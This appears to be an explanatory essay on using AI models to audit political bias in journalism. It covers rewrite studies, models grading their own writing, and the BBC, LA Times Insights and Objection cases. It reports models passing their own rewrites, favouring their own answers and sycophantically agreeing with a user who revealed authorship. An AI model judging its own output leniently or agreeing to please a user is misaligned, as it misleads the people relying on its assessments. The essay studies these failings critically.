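Suppose the model now scores the article −2 and lists as a flaw that it omits what economists say about housing supply. The swing from +3 is much larger than the usual variation between runs, but the apparent contradiction comes from the rewrite. The first critique's only objection was that the writer named no economist, and the rewriting model, which had no name to add, deleted the sentence. The auditor should restore the claim with a real economist's name and run the audit again. If the score still shows a lean towards the cap's supporters, the model's advice probably went too far.

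Rewrites meant to remove bias often lose facts. In *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing*, Schlicht, Altiok and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 rewrite 50 biased sentences from the BABE dataset. Two news editors judged that 62% to 86% of the rewrites were unbiased, depending on the model, but that only 16% to 38% kept all the facts.

In one case, the original sentence reported that state and local officials had "blind-sided" the Trump administration by agreeing to accept refugees. GPT-4 wrote only that the officials had chosen to accept them. This removed the loaded word, but also the information that the decision had surprised the administration. An audit of the rewrite alone would not show this omission, so someone has to compare the facts in the two versions first.

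The same researchers asked the three models, all now old, to grade the rewrites on the editors' five points. Agreement with the editors was close to zero, with kappas from −0.05 to 0.20. The models gave top marks for accuracy and grammar where the editors gave lower ones. Such uniform marks keep kappa near zero, so the low kappas mean that the models failed to distinguish between better and worse rewrites, not that they held opposite views to the editors.

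Kuo and colleagues came closest to a full rewrite-and-retest check. GPT-4o Mini rewrote paragraphs of crime reporting that it had flagged as biased, then judged its own rewrites, and five people also judged each rewrite. The first of three prompts targeted the writer's own language, the second also covered biased quotations, and the third most strongly emphasized neutral, abstract wording. The table shows the share of rewritten paragraphs with no remaining bias.

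| Original paragraph | Judge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately biased | GPT-4o Mini | 84.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Moderately biased | People | 55.2% | 55.4% | 56.4% |
| Extremely biased | GPT-4o Mini | 74.4% | 72.0% | 86.4% |
| Extremely biased | People | 32.1% | 44.2% | 44.8% |

GPT-4o Mini passed far more of its own rewrites than people did. Moving from the second prompt to the third, which produced blander wording, raised the model's pass rate for extremely biased paragraphs by 14.4 percentage points but raised the human rate by only 0.6. The study did not check whether any rewrites were biased in the opposite direction. It also did not have a second model judge them, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o Mini was more likely to pass its own work or bland writing in general.

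*Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) found a similar gap. OpenAI's o3-mini softened the wording of ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning channel, for instance by changing "attack" to "criticism". The 176 Republicans who read a mix of original and softened headlines rated the softened ones only 0.09 points lower for anti-conservative bias on a scale from 0 to 6, a difference that could easily be chance. When o3-mini simulated the same 176 readers, the ratings fell by 0.44. Five other OpenAI models also predicted an improvement that did not occur.

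A separate group of Republicans who saw both versions side by side did rate the softened ones slightly less biased, at 59.4 out of 100 compared with 63.1 for the originals. In a second experiment, o3-mini changed the framing as well as the words, and conservatives then found the headlines more trustworthy and more complete. Liberals did not react against the new versions, although three of the six models had predicted that they would. This suggests that replacing "rammed through" in the Carrow article may matter less to sceptical readers than adding the tenant.

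### How models judge their own writing

The first and fourth tests can ask a model to judge text that it wrote. Lin and colleagues found an early sign that this can be a problem. In their continuation experiment, GPT-3.5 labelled about 70% of its own continuations "centre", while the researchers' other measures, which matched the text to existing articles, put the figure at about 15%. They conclude that the model tends to treat its own writing as objective.

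That conclusion goes too far. GPT-3.5 also called about 58% of the human-written articles in the same collection "centre", so most of the 70% probably reflects centre collapse rather than favouritism. The 15% is not a true rate either, because those methods sorted text into left, centre and right in their own ways. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 three human articles about the same event for comparison, its labels followed a pattern similar to that of one of those methods. An auditor can also give the model other outlets' reports for comparison.

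In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias* (Trhlik and Stenetorp, 2024), by contrast, models judged their own writing more harshly. Nine models wrote articles from the summaries of 2,100 real ones, 56,700 in all, and five models judged how far the articles had moved left or right from the originals. Each judge saw the same direction of bias in its own articles as in the whole group's, but more of it. Llama 2-Chat judged the models' articles to be further right than the other judges did, and judged its own to be the furthest right. Separate classifiers trained on labelled news, however, placed Llama 2-Chat among the most left-leaning writers. A model can therefore be harsh on its own text and still get the direction of its bias wrong.

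Recognizing neutral writing is also different from preferring it. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small open models on sets of three model-written articles. Each set had a socialist, a capitalist and a neutral article on the same economic headline. With detailed guidelines, the models identified the neutral article 68% to 85% of the time, compared with a third by chance, and their kappas with human judges were 0.40 to 0.47. But when asked which article they preferred, the models chose the neutral one only 27% to 40% of the time. An auditor should therefore ask whether a text meets a stated standard rather than which of two texts is better.

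Studies outside news disagree about how much models favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions. On average, each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and answer quality did not explain the difference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models still favoured their own answers when they graded against a fixed list of criteria, especially when they recognized an answer as theirs.

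Other researchers think much of this preference is a measurement error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model competing against a weak one may prefer its own answers every time and be right. Chae and colleagues found no general self-preference in their unlabelled trials after controlling for quality and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. However, their models chose from a fixed list of story ingredients, so there was no writing style to recognize. A critique has a style that remains after the signature is removed. Giving the unsigned critique to another company's model is a sensible precaution, even though different models often make the same mistakes.

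It is also uncertain whether a second look improves a judgement. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot" in which models miss their own errors despite knowing enough to correct them. Stronger models are not always better at correcting themselves. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own mistakes 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a more accurate DeepSeek model, perhaps because the stronger model's remaining mistakes were harder to fix. There is little evidence from news, but it is discouraging. GPT-4o scored lowest on the AllSides articles when it revised its first answer.

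An anonymous blog post, *ChatGPT Detects Bias in Its Own Report*, shows how convincing a self-critique can look. The blogger thought ChatGPT had given a slanted account of a dispute between the polling site FiveThirtyEight and the pollster Rasmussen Reports. The blogger pasted the account into a new chat without saying who wrote it, and ChatGPT rated it "center-left". When the blogger revealed that ChatGPT had written the account, it agreed that it had been analysing its own bias and offered reasons for that bias.

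The unsigned audit flagged specific problems, but some of the flags were weak. It treated "overdue accountability" as the writer's own loaded phrase, although the account had attributed that opinion to one side of the dispute. ChatGPT's later admission adds little, because models tend to agree with users and ChatGPT could only guess at the cause. Pasting in an account slanted towards FiveThirtyEight's critics would have been a useful check of whether ChatGPT found the opposite lean.

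### What a failed test proves

A critique that breaks its own rules can still be right about the article. "Rammed through" is loaded even if the critic later writes "hit piece", so the critic's own language is no reason to dismiss the flag.

A failed consistency test shows that something needs to change, but not what. If a critique flags "economists" and then relies on "housing experts", the standard may be too strict, the critique may have a real fault, or the standard may suit news reports but not critiques. Similarly, if the model flags "economists" in one Carrow article but not "researchers" in the other, the first flag may be unwarranted or the second article may need one too. An editor who thinks reporters should name their experts would keep the first flag and add the missing one.

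Some standards for news articles do not apply to a critique, which has a different purpose. A reporter describing a dispute should usually let both sides speak, but a critic is arguing for a conclusion and does not need to give half the space to praise. The fault in the second row of the earlier table is therefore minor. A critic should still mention anything in the article that would weaken the conclusion, such as sentence 5.

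*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) offers four questions for assessing a model's own prose, which an auditor could apply to the critique. Does the text treat one position as the only defensible one? Does it use loaded contrasts or hedge only one side's claims? Does it leave out one side's facts or arguments? Does it make moral judgements that go beyond the evidence? The last question needs care because a critique is supposed to make judgements. It can reasonably call a sentence unfair because it names no source, but calling the article a "hit piece" gives no evidence for the judgement.

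The judge's strictness also affects the result, as the gap between Claude and DeepSeek in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* showed. A critique that fails an audit by a judge as strict as Claude may be no worse than most other texts. To check, the auditor can give the same judge a few well-regarded reviews written by people and see how many fail.

### A slanted critic that passes

Passing all four tests does not show that a critic is fair. A model could pass them all while treating "rent control" as a loaded term and "rent stabilisation" as the neutral one. Many opponents of the policy would say that these labels should be reversed, or at least that the model has adopted the supporters' vocabulary.

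A model's critique can be perfectly consistent and still push every article towards one side's language. Suppose the model flags every use of "rent control", in articles on either side, and always uses "rent stabilisation" itself. Its critique is calm and quotes every phrase it objects to, and each flag supports the verdict by the model's own rule. When a reporter makes the suggested changes, the new version passes.

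A critic whose idea of the centre is too far left or right could also pass these tests, because it would apply the same mistaken centre to every text, including its own. Repeating the tests would not expose the problem, but the auditor could expose it by asking people from both sides of the dispute which words they consider neutral before showing them the critique. If their answers conflict, the editor has to choose a term and be ready to explain the choice.

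### Where to stop

An audit of a critique has its own selection and emphasis, so someone could audit it too, and so on with no natural end. A model that looks for faults will often find some, even in a fair text. At the 3% false-alarm rate assumed earlier for each of the checklist's 27 types, the chance that three fair texts would all pass is 0.97⁸¹, or about 8%.

Each extra round also adds less information. If the same model writes every critique, it can apply the same mistaken standard in all of them. A different model may catch some errors, but its critique will need checking too.

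One round is usually enough, because people can settle the questions that remain. Anyone can check whether a quotation is in the article, and a reporter can find out whether a missing fact is true. The editor decides whether news reports should name every expert, and asking the model again cannot make that decision more objective.

In the Carrow case, the editor changes "rammed through" to "approved", asks the reporter to name an economist and interview a tenant, and has someone look up local rents. Another critique might object to the words "hit piece", but it would not change any of those tasks, so the editor has no reason to ask for one.

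## AI verdicts on journalism in public use

An editor who audits an article in private can drop a weak criticism before anyone else sees it. A published verdict can change what readers think of the article and damage the reporter's reputation, and a later correction may not reach the same readers. In three prominent cases, the parties behind the verdicts also had an interest in the result: a lawyer who accused the BBC of bias against Israel, a newspaper owner who wanted to change his own opinion pages, and a company that took payment from people unhappy with their press coverage.

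### The Asserson report on the BBC

In September 2024, the lawyer Trevor Asserson and a team of researchers published a report on the BBC's coverage of the Israel–Hamas war from 7 October 2023 to 7 February 2024. According to PPC Land's *Report finds significant bias in BBC's coverage of Israel-Hamas war*, they examined more than eight million words of articles, podcasts, broadcasts and social media posts in English and Arabic. They used human reviewers and ChatGPT 4 to judge how much sympathy the coverage evoked for each side, and found significantly more for Palestinians than for Israelis. The team also accused the BBC of breaking its own rules, which The Jerusalem Post reported under the headline *BBC breaches its own editorial guidelines 1,500 times over Israel-Hamas War*.

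The BBC said it would consider the report but had "serious questions" about it, especially its "heavy reliance on AI to analyse impartiality". The same statement, quoted in GB News' *Richard Tice blasts BBC bias over Israel-Hamas war*, said the BBC's duty was "due impartiality", not the "balance of sympathy" that Asserson proposed. Weeks later, the BBC went further and called this use of AI "unreliable and unproven", as quoted in Deadline's *BBC says AI study accusing it of pattern of bias against Israel*.

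The BBC's objection to a balance of sympathy is strong. If a reporter writes in the flattest language that an air strike killed a family of six, readers will sympathize with the family, and no fair rewording would prevent that. A sympathy score therefore measures the events as well as the writing, and far more Palestinians than Israelis died in those four months. A better test would compare reports of similar events, such as attacks that killed similar numbers of civilians on each side.

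The report's word counts have a related weakness. The team found that BBC coverage associated Israel with genocide 283 times and Hamas 19 times. But South Africa brought a genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice in December 2023, and the court held hearings in January. Covering the case would have raised any broadcaster's count for Israel, whatever the broadcaster's own view.

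The Jerusalem Post also reports that the BBC identified Hamas as a terrorist organization in only 409 of 12,459 cases, or about 3%. If those cases are mentions of the name, the percentage depends heavily on how often each article repeats the name. An outlet that described Hamas as a terrorist organization once in every article, and used the name nine more times, would score 10%. The share of articles that include the description would be a fairer measure.

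Asserson's team defended its use of ChatGPT by saying that it was "not subject to inherent human subjective judgement" (p. 23 of the report, quoted in Media Reform Coalition's *BBC, bias and Gaza*). The version of this critique published in Byline Times (2024) argues that the people who write the questions have opinions even if the model does not, and that models learn from text that major news organizations helped to produce.

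Later experiments support the critics on this point. When Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names, the Claude model judging their texts rated far fewer of them as favouring Israel. The three models that Chandra and colleagues used disagreed on whether the BBC's coverage of Israel and Hamas leaned left or right, so an analyst using only one of them could have published either conclusion.

In The Jewish Chronicle's *My forensic report exposes the scale of BBC bias against Israel* (2024), Asserson argues that his human and AI analyses strengthen each other. They do to some extent, because a result that people also reached is unlikely to be a quirk of ChatGPT. The BBC's complaint about AI also doesn't address the human analysis. But if the people and the model were both measuring sympathy, their agreement doesn't show that sympathy was the right thing to measure.

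### Insights at the Los Angeles Times

Patrick Soon-Shiong, a medical entrepreneur, bought the Los Angeles Times in 2018. In late 2024 he stopped the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris for president and talked about adding a "bias meter". The Associated Press's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025) reports that critics accused him of trying to please Donald Trump. He denied this and said he wanted to keep the opinion pages from becoming an "echo chamber".

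In *A letter to readers* (2025), Soon-Shiong announced a Los Angeles Times feature called Insights on 3 March 2025. It appeared on some pieces that the newspaper labelled "Voices", which included columns, editorials, reviews and other writing from a point of view. Each analysis had a political label, a summary of the writer's ideas and different views on the subject. The labels were Left, Center Left, Center, Center Right and Right, according to TheWrap's *LA Times Embraces AI to Give ‘Political Rating’ Bias Meter to Opinion Stories*. The newspaper produced the labels with a company called Particle.news and used Perplexity's AI for other parts of the analysis.

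The letter said that the paper's editorial staff did not create the analysis. It also asked readers to report errors, which left them with some of the checking an editor would normally do before publication.

The first serious problem came within a day, with a column by Gustavo Arellano about a Ku Klux Klan rally that more than 20,000 people had attended in Anaheim, California, a century earlier. One of the AI's notes said that local histories sometimes presented the Klan of the 1920s as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement". Another said that, according to critics, attention to the Klan's past influence distracted from Anaheim's identity as a diverse city. Ryan Mac, a New York Times journalist, drew attention to the notes on social media, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The Los Angeles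 Times removed Insights from the column on 4 March, according to TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*.

The AI's full note is ambiguous, though many people concluded that it defended the Klan. It ended with "minimizing its ideological threat", which read as a criticism of the local histories. Arellano pointed out on 7 March that news reports had left those words out, and the Associated Press's April story also quotes the note without them. According to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter After KKK Snafu*, managing editor Hector Becerra told staff that the note "did not defend the KKK", but that its backward phrasing had led some people to misread it.

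Becerra's defence holds for the sentence but not for the feature, because the paper had presented the note as one of the "different views" on Arellano's subject. A remark that some local histories play down the Klan's ideology is not a reply to a column about a Klan rally, and an editor would probably have cut or rewritten it. The journalists who shortened the quotation also made a mistake, because their cut changed its meaning.

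Insights is easy to confuse with the bias meter, which the paper never launched. TheWrap added an editor's note explaining the difference. In a meeting on 4 April, Becerra thanked God that there was "no real bias meter" and said nobody had been a great fan of the idea. Still, a label such as "Center Left" gives much the same information as a meter reading. The distinction between lean and bias is more important. Soon-Shiong's letter said that Insights did not assess an article's quality, so the labels described lean, which an opinion column is supposed to have.

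The labels could mislead even as a measure of political lean. Matt Lewis, a new columnist who describes himself as a Reagan Republican and once worked for Tucker Carlson's Daily Caller, wrote that callousness was central to Trump's second administration. Insights labelled the column "center-left". Lewis assumed the reason was his criticism of Trump. Many conservatives have attacked Trump on conservative grounds, so a model that treats opposition to him as left-wing will often misplace them.

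Lewis nonetheless liked the feature. He told the Associated Press that the counterpoints gave readers more context and were "very fair". The one on his column included the argument that limits on birthright citizenship and refugee admissions protect American workers. People do make that argument in the policy debate, and some readers may not have seen it elsewhere.

Other counterpoints had less substance. When a contributor wrote about possible cuts to the federal agency that monitors the oceans and atmosphere, the counterpoint was that Trump's supporters saw the cuts as part of a wider effort to shrink government. This identifies who disagrees with the writer but gives no reason to think the agency could do its job with less money.

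The Klan note raises the problem of false balance more directly. A feature that attaches opposing views to a column has to produce some even when no serious ones exist. Asking a model what biases an article contains, without allowing it to answer that there are none, creates the same problem. Insights might have worked better if the model could reply that it had found no serious counterargument, and if an editor had approved each one it did find.

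The Los Angeles Times removed Insights from Arellano's piece but kept it on other opinion pieces. It did not use the feature on news stories. Its page describing the feature, *L.A. Times Insights*, was still online in July 2026, but that does not show how many articles still carried the analysis.

### Objection

Objection, which launched in April 2026, let people pay for an AI verdict on any story, whether or not it was about them. Its founder, Aron D'Souza, is a lawyer best known for leading the lawsuit that bankrupted the news site Gawker in 2016. The billionaire Peter Thiel funded that lawsuit and backed Objection. Popular Information's *An oligarch’s dystopian scheme to discredit journalism with AI* puts the starting price at $2,000, while The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* (2026) found fees of $2,500 to $5,000 in different places on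 Objection's website.

A challenge went through these stages:

1. A customer paid the fee and named the statement in dispute.
2. A human investigator collected evidence. The company said that its investigators included award-winning journalists and former CIA and FBI agents.
3. The system ranked the evidence by its "proximity to the underlying event". Documents, court filings, emails and transaction records came first, and anonymous sources "lacking a traceable origin" came last.
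4. The company invited the journalist to respond.
5. A "jury" of AI models judged the claim. Tech & Business' *Thiel-backed startup Objection uses AI to judge journalism* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Google. Such a mix is less independent than it looks, since different companies' models often make the same mistakes.
6. The company published the verdict. It also gave individual reporters a score for trustworthiness, called the Honor Index.

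D'Souza described the service as private arbitration, which The Intercept notes would require both sides to agree. But according to Novara Media's *A New Startup Lets Rich People Use AI to Target Journalists* (2026), Objection would publish its verdict even if the journalist did not reply, so a reporter could decline to take part and still appear on the site as the losing side. Salon's *Thiel-backed AI project to block bad press looks like a bust* (2026) predicted that the project would fail if reporters refused to cooperate. Their refusal would weaken Objection's claim to be a court, but it would not protect them from a damaging search result.

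The first case concerned a five-year-old Hollywood Reporter profile of Michael Sackler, a film financier and an heir to the family behind the drug company Purdue Pharma. On 21 April, the journalist who wrote the profile received an email saying that "someone has filed an objection", with a link to a page where Sackler had paid to have the article assessed. beSpacific's *Peter Thiel-Backed Tribunal Is Putting Journalists on Trial* reproduces the opening of the journalist's account, which describes the email as a new form of a familiar kind of backlash that includes angry calls to editors, online abuse and the occasional threat of violence.

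D'Souza told the journalist, "You're Exhibit A", and explained that the verdict was part of a soft launch. In the passage quoted by Talking Biz News, he also described his ideal customer as someone like Sackler, with "low distribution but high wealth", rather than Elon Musk, who can reach hundreds of millions of people on his own platform. This describes the market more candidly than Objection's homepage, which promises "everyone" an affordable way to dispute what the media publish.

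Another case shows how much depended on the human investigation. Objection challenged a statement in the Mirror, a British newspaper, that Amazon employees had to work around a dead colleague. The claim came from another outlet, The Western Edge, which the Mirror had credited. The Intercept found that Objection's evidence included other articles repeating the claim, one of them from People magazine, but not the original report. By Objection's own ranking, the original should have counted for more than the articles that repeated it. A model that judged only the collected evidence could not have made up for the missing report.

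D'Souza replied that repeating a defamatory claim is no defence in law, and a publisher can indeed be liable for repeating one. But the tribunal had to find out whether the claim was true, and for that it needed the original reporting.

Objection listed the person looking into the Mirror's story only as an "anonymous investigator". D'Souza said that a rich or powerful person might otherwise try to bribe the investigator, and that the company would publish the name when the case ended. Reporters withhold their sources' names for much the same reason, to protect them from powerful people. The cases differ in that a whistleblower may need protection for years. But if the risk of pressure justifies an anonymous investigator, it is also a reason not to put anonymous sources at the bottom of every ranking.

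The website went down in late May 2026, soon after D'Souza spoke to The Intercept. At the end of June, it showed only a notice that the company was "rebuilding for an epistemic and primary sourced future". D'Souza said customers had asked for more complex investigations and were willing to pay much more for them. If he relaunches with those more expensive investigations, the service will be even harder for ordinary people to afford.

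### Effects on readers

Joshua Benton argues in *There’s another reason the L.A. Times’ AI-generated opinion ratings are bad* (2025) that the Insights labels, whether or not they are accurate, make opinion pieces less persuasive by "increasing the cost of changing your mind". A conservative reader might find a column on housing convincing until a label identifies it as "Left". Agreeing with the column would then mean siding with the other camp as well as accepting an argument.

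A correct label could also make readers more receptive, because some conservatives would take criticism of Trump more seriously if they knew it came from a Reagan Republican. The "center-left" label on Lewis's column suggested nearly the reverse, so it may have put off the readers he was best placed to persuade.

Mariel Garza, who resigned as the paper's editorials editor after the decision not to endorse Harris, thought readers did not need such help and called the idea of a bias meter "kind of an insult to intelligence". The Associated Press asked the paper's management how readers were responding to Insights but got no reply.

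A newspaper could easily test Benton's argument by showing the label to a random half of readers, hiding it from the rest, and asking everyone for their opinion on the issue before and after reading. If the label cut the share of readers who moved towards the writer's view from 20% to 15%, the experiment would need about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The newspaper would have to use real readers, because models are poor substitutes. In the headline experiment by Feroz and Kunst, several models predicted an improvement that real Republicans barely noticed.

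### Speed and cost

Straight Arrow News' *This startup wants AI to police the media* reports that Objection promised verdicts in as few as three days, compared with years for a lawsuit. This is an advantage for someone a newspaper has wronged, because a false story does most of its damage in the first days and few people can afford a libel lawyer. A journalist might also prefer an unfavourable AI verdict to a lawsuit that could bankrupt the publisher, as happened to Gawker.

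But even a low fee for complainants can create a lot of work for a reporter. Someone with $100,000 to spend could file 50 challenges at $2,000 each. If each one took a reporter two days to answer, that would be 100 working days, or about five months. A court can penalize people who bring repeated baseless claims, and a private tribunal would need a similar rule, though its income from challenges would give it a reason not to adopt one.

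The fee also affects whose stories get reviewed. Suppose two reporters write only accurate articles, and the tribunal wrongly rules against one accurate article in ten. One reporter covers billionaires, who challenge 20 of her stories, while the other covers village fairs and is never challenged. The first reporter can expect two false verdicts and has an 88% chance of at least one. A trust score that counted verdicts against reporters would rank her below him, although their work was equally accurate. To avoid this, the tribunal would have to review a random sample of each reporter's articles.

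### The same rules for everyone

D'Souza's best argument is that human referees are biased too. He told The Intercept that visitors to the big newspaper groups' headquarters can feel the presence of the families that own the groups. The Intercept accepts much of his diagnosis and cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which only 28% of Americans said they trusted the media.

D'Souza cited a paper by two legal scholars at the University of Chicago as evidence that AI would apply rules more evenly. In one of its tests, a GPT model followed precedent 99% of the time, compared with 61% for human judges. The scholars reject the conclusion that the model was the better judge. They observe that it decided cases as law students do, whereas experienced judges sometimes depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad result.

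D'Souza answered that such freedom allows prejudice, as when a judge is more lenient with an attractive defendant. His point is fair for courts, where legislators and higher courts have usually settled the rules beforehand. Journalism has fewer settled rules, so the company that runs an AI tribunal also has to write them. A bad rule does more harm when a machine applies it without exception.

A tribunal that always ranks documents above anonymous sources applies the same rule to every reporter, but the rule weighs most heavily on those who investigate secretive organizations. Suppose three engineers separately tell a reporter that their employer hid a safety fault, and the company produces an internal memo saying the product passed its tests. The tribunal would favour the memo over the unnamed engineers, even though the company wrote it and chose to release it.

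Supporters can reply that readers have no way to question an unnamed source, who may be mistaken or pursuing a grudge. Good editors share that worry, so they ask who the source is and look for corroboration. D'Souza adds that scientists do not rely on anonymous sources and submit to peer review, but many journals keep their reviewers anonymous so that they can speak freely, which weakens the comparison. A tribunal could let reporters identify a source to it in confidence, but the source would then have to trust a company paid by the subject of the story.

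### Reasons that readers can check

An AI referee can write out its reasons and quote the evidence for each one, which few editors do when they decide how to present a story. D'Souza wants journalists to be equally open, and asked why they publish only a small part of the material behind an article when storage is unlimited. The Intercept replies that many data journalists already publish their code and datasets, and that Objection's own AI system was proprietary. The Chicago scholars make the deeper objection that nobody understands how these models reach their decisions.

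That last objection also applies to people, because a judge's written opinion is an incomplete record of the judge's thinking. Readers can still check whether the quoted evidence exists and supports the conclusion, but they need the evidence itself, the exact prompt and the answers from every run. Without these, a polished explanation may only make a doubtful verdict more persuasive.

### Choosing the question and the run

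The person who commissions an AI verdict can also shape it without editing the model's answer. Techdirt's *The LA Times’ Political Rating “AI” Is A Silly Joke* accuses Soon-Shiong of using the technology to validate the biases of wealthy media owners. There is no direct evidence that he chose the labels or counterpoints to suit his politics, and the label on Lewis's column did not obviously help him. But he decided that every analysis would include opposing views, which produced the note on the Klan column.

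Someone who wants a particular verdict can also run the model repeatedly and publish only the run that gives it. If a model wrongly calls a fair article slanted in 20% of runs, ten runs have an 89% chance of producing that verdict at least once. Trying several prompts or models raises the chance further. Human experts can also be chosen for their opinions, but hiring ten of them takes time and money, and some may complain if the client hides their conclusions.

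Supporters' best reply is that easy reruns help the other side just as much. If Asserson's team had published every article and prompt in usable form, the BBC could have repeated the analysis with another model or applied it to a rival broadcaster's coverage of the same weeks. A high sympathy score for Palestinians at every broadcaster would have suggested that the events being covered caused the score, while a much higher score at the BBC would have strengthened Asserson's case.

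An auditor could prevent most selective reporting by publishing the list of articles, the prompt, the model and the number of runs before the audit starts. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for the same reason. The outlet under review could also propose its own prompt, and the auditor could publish the results from both prompts.
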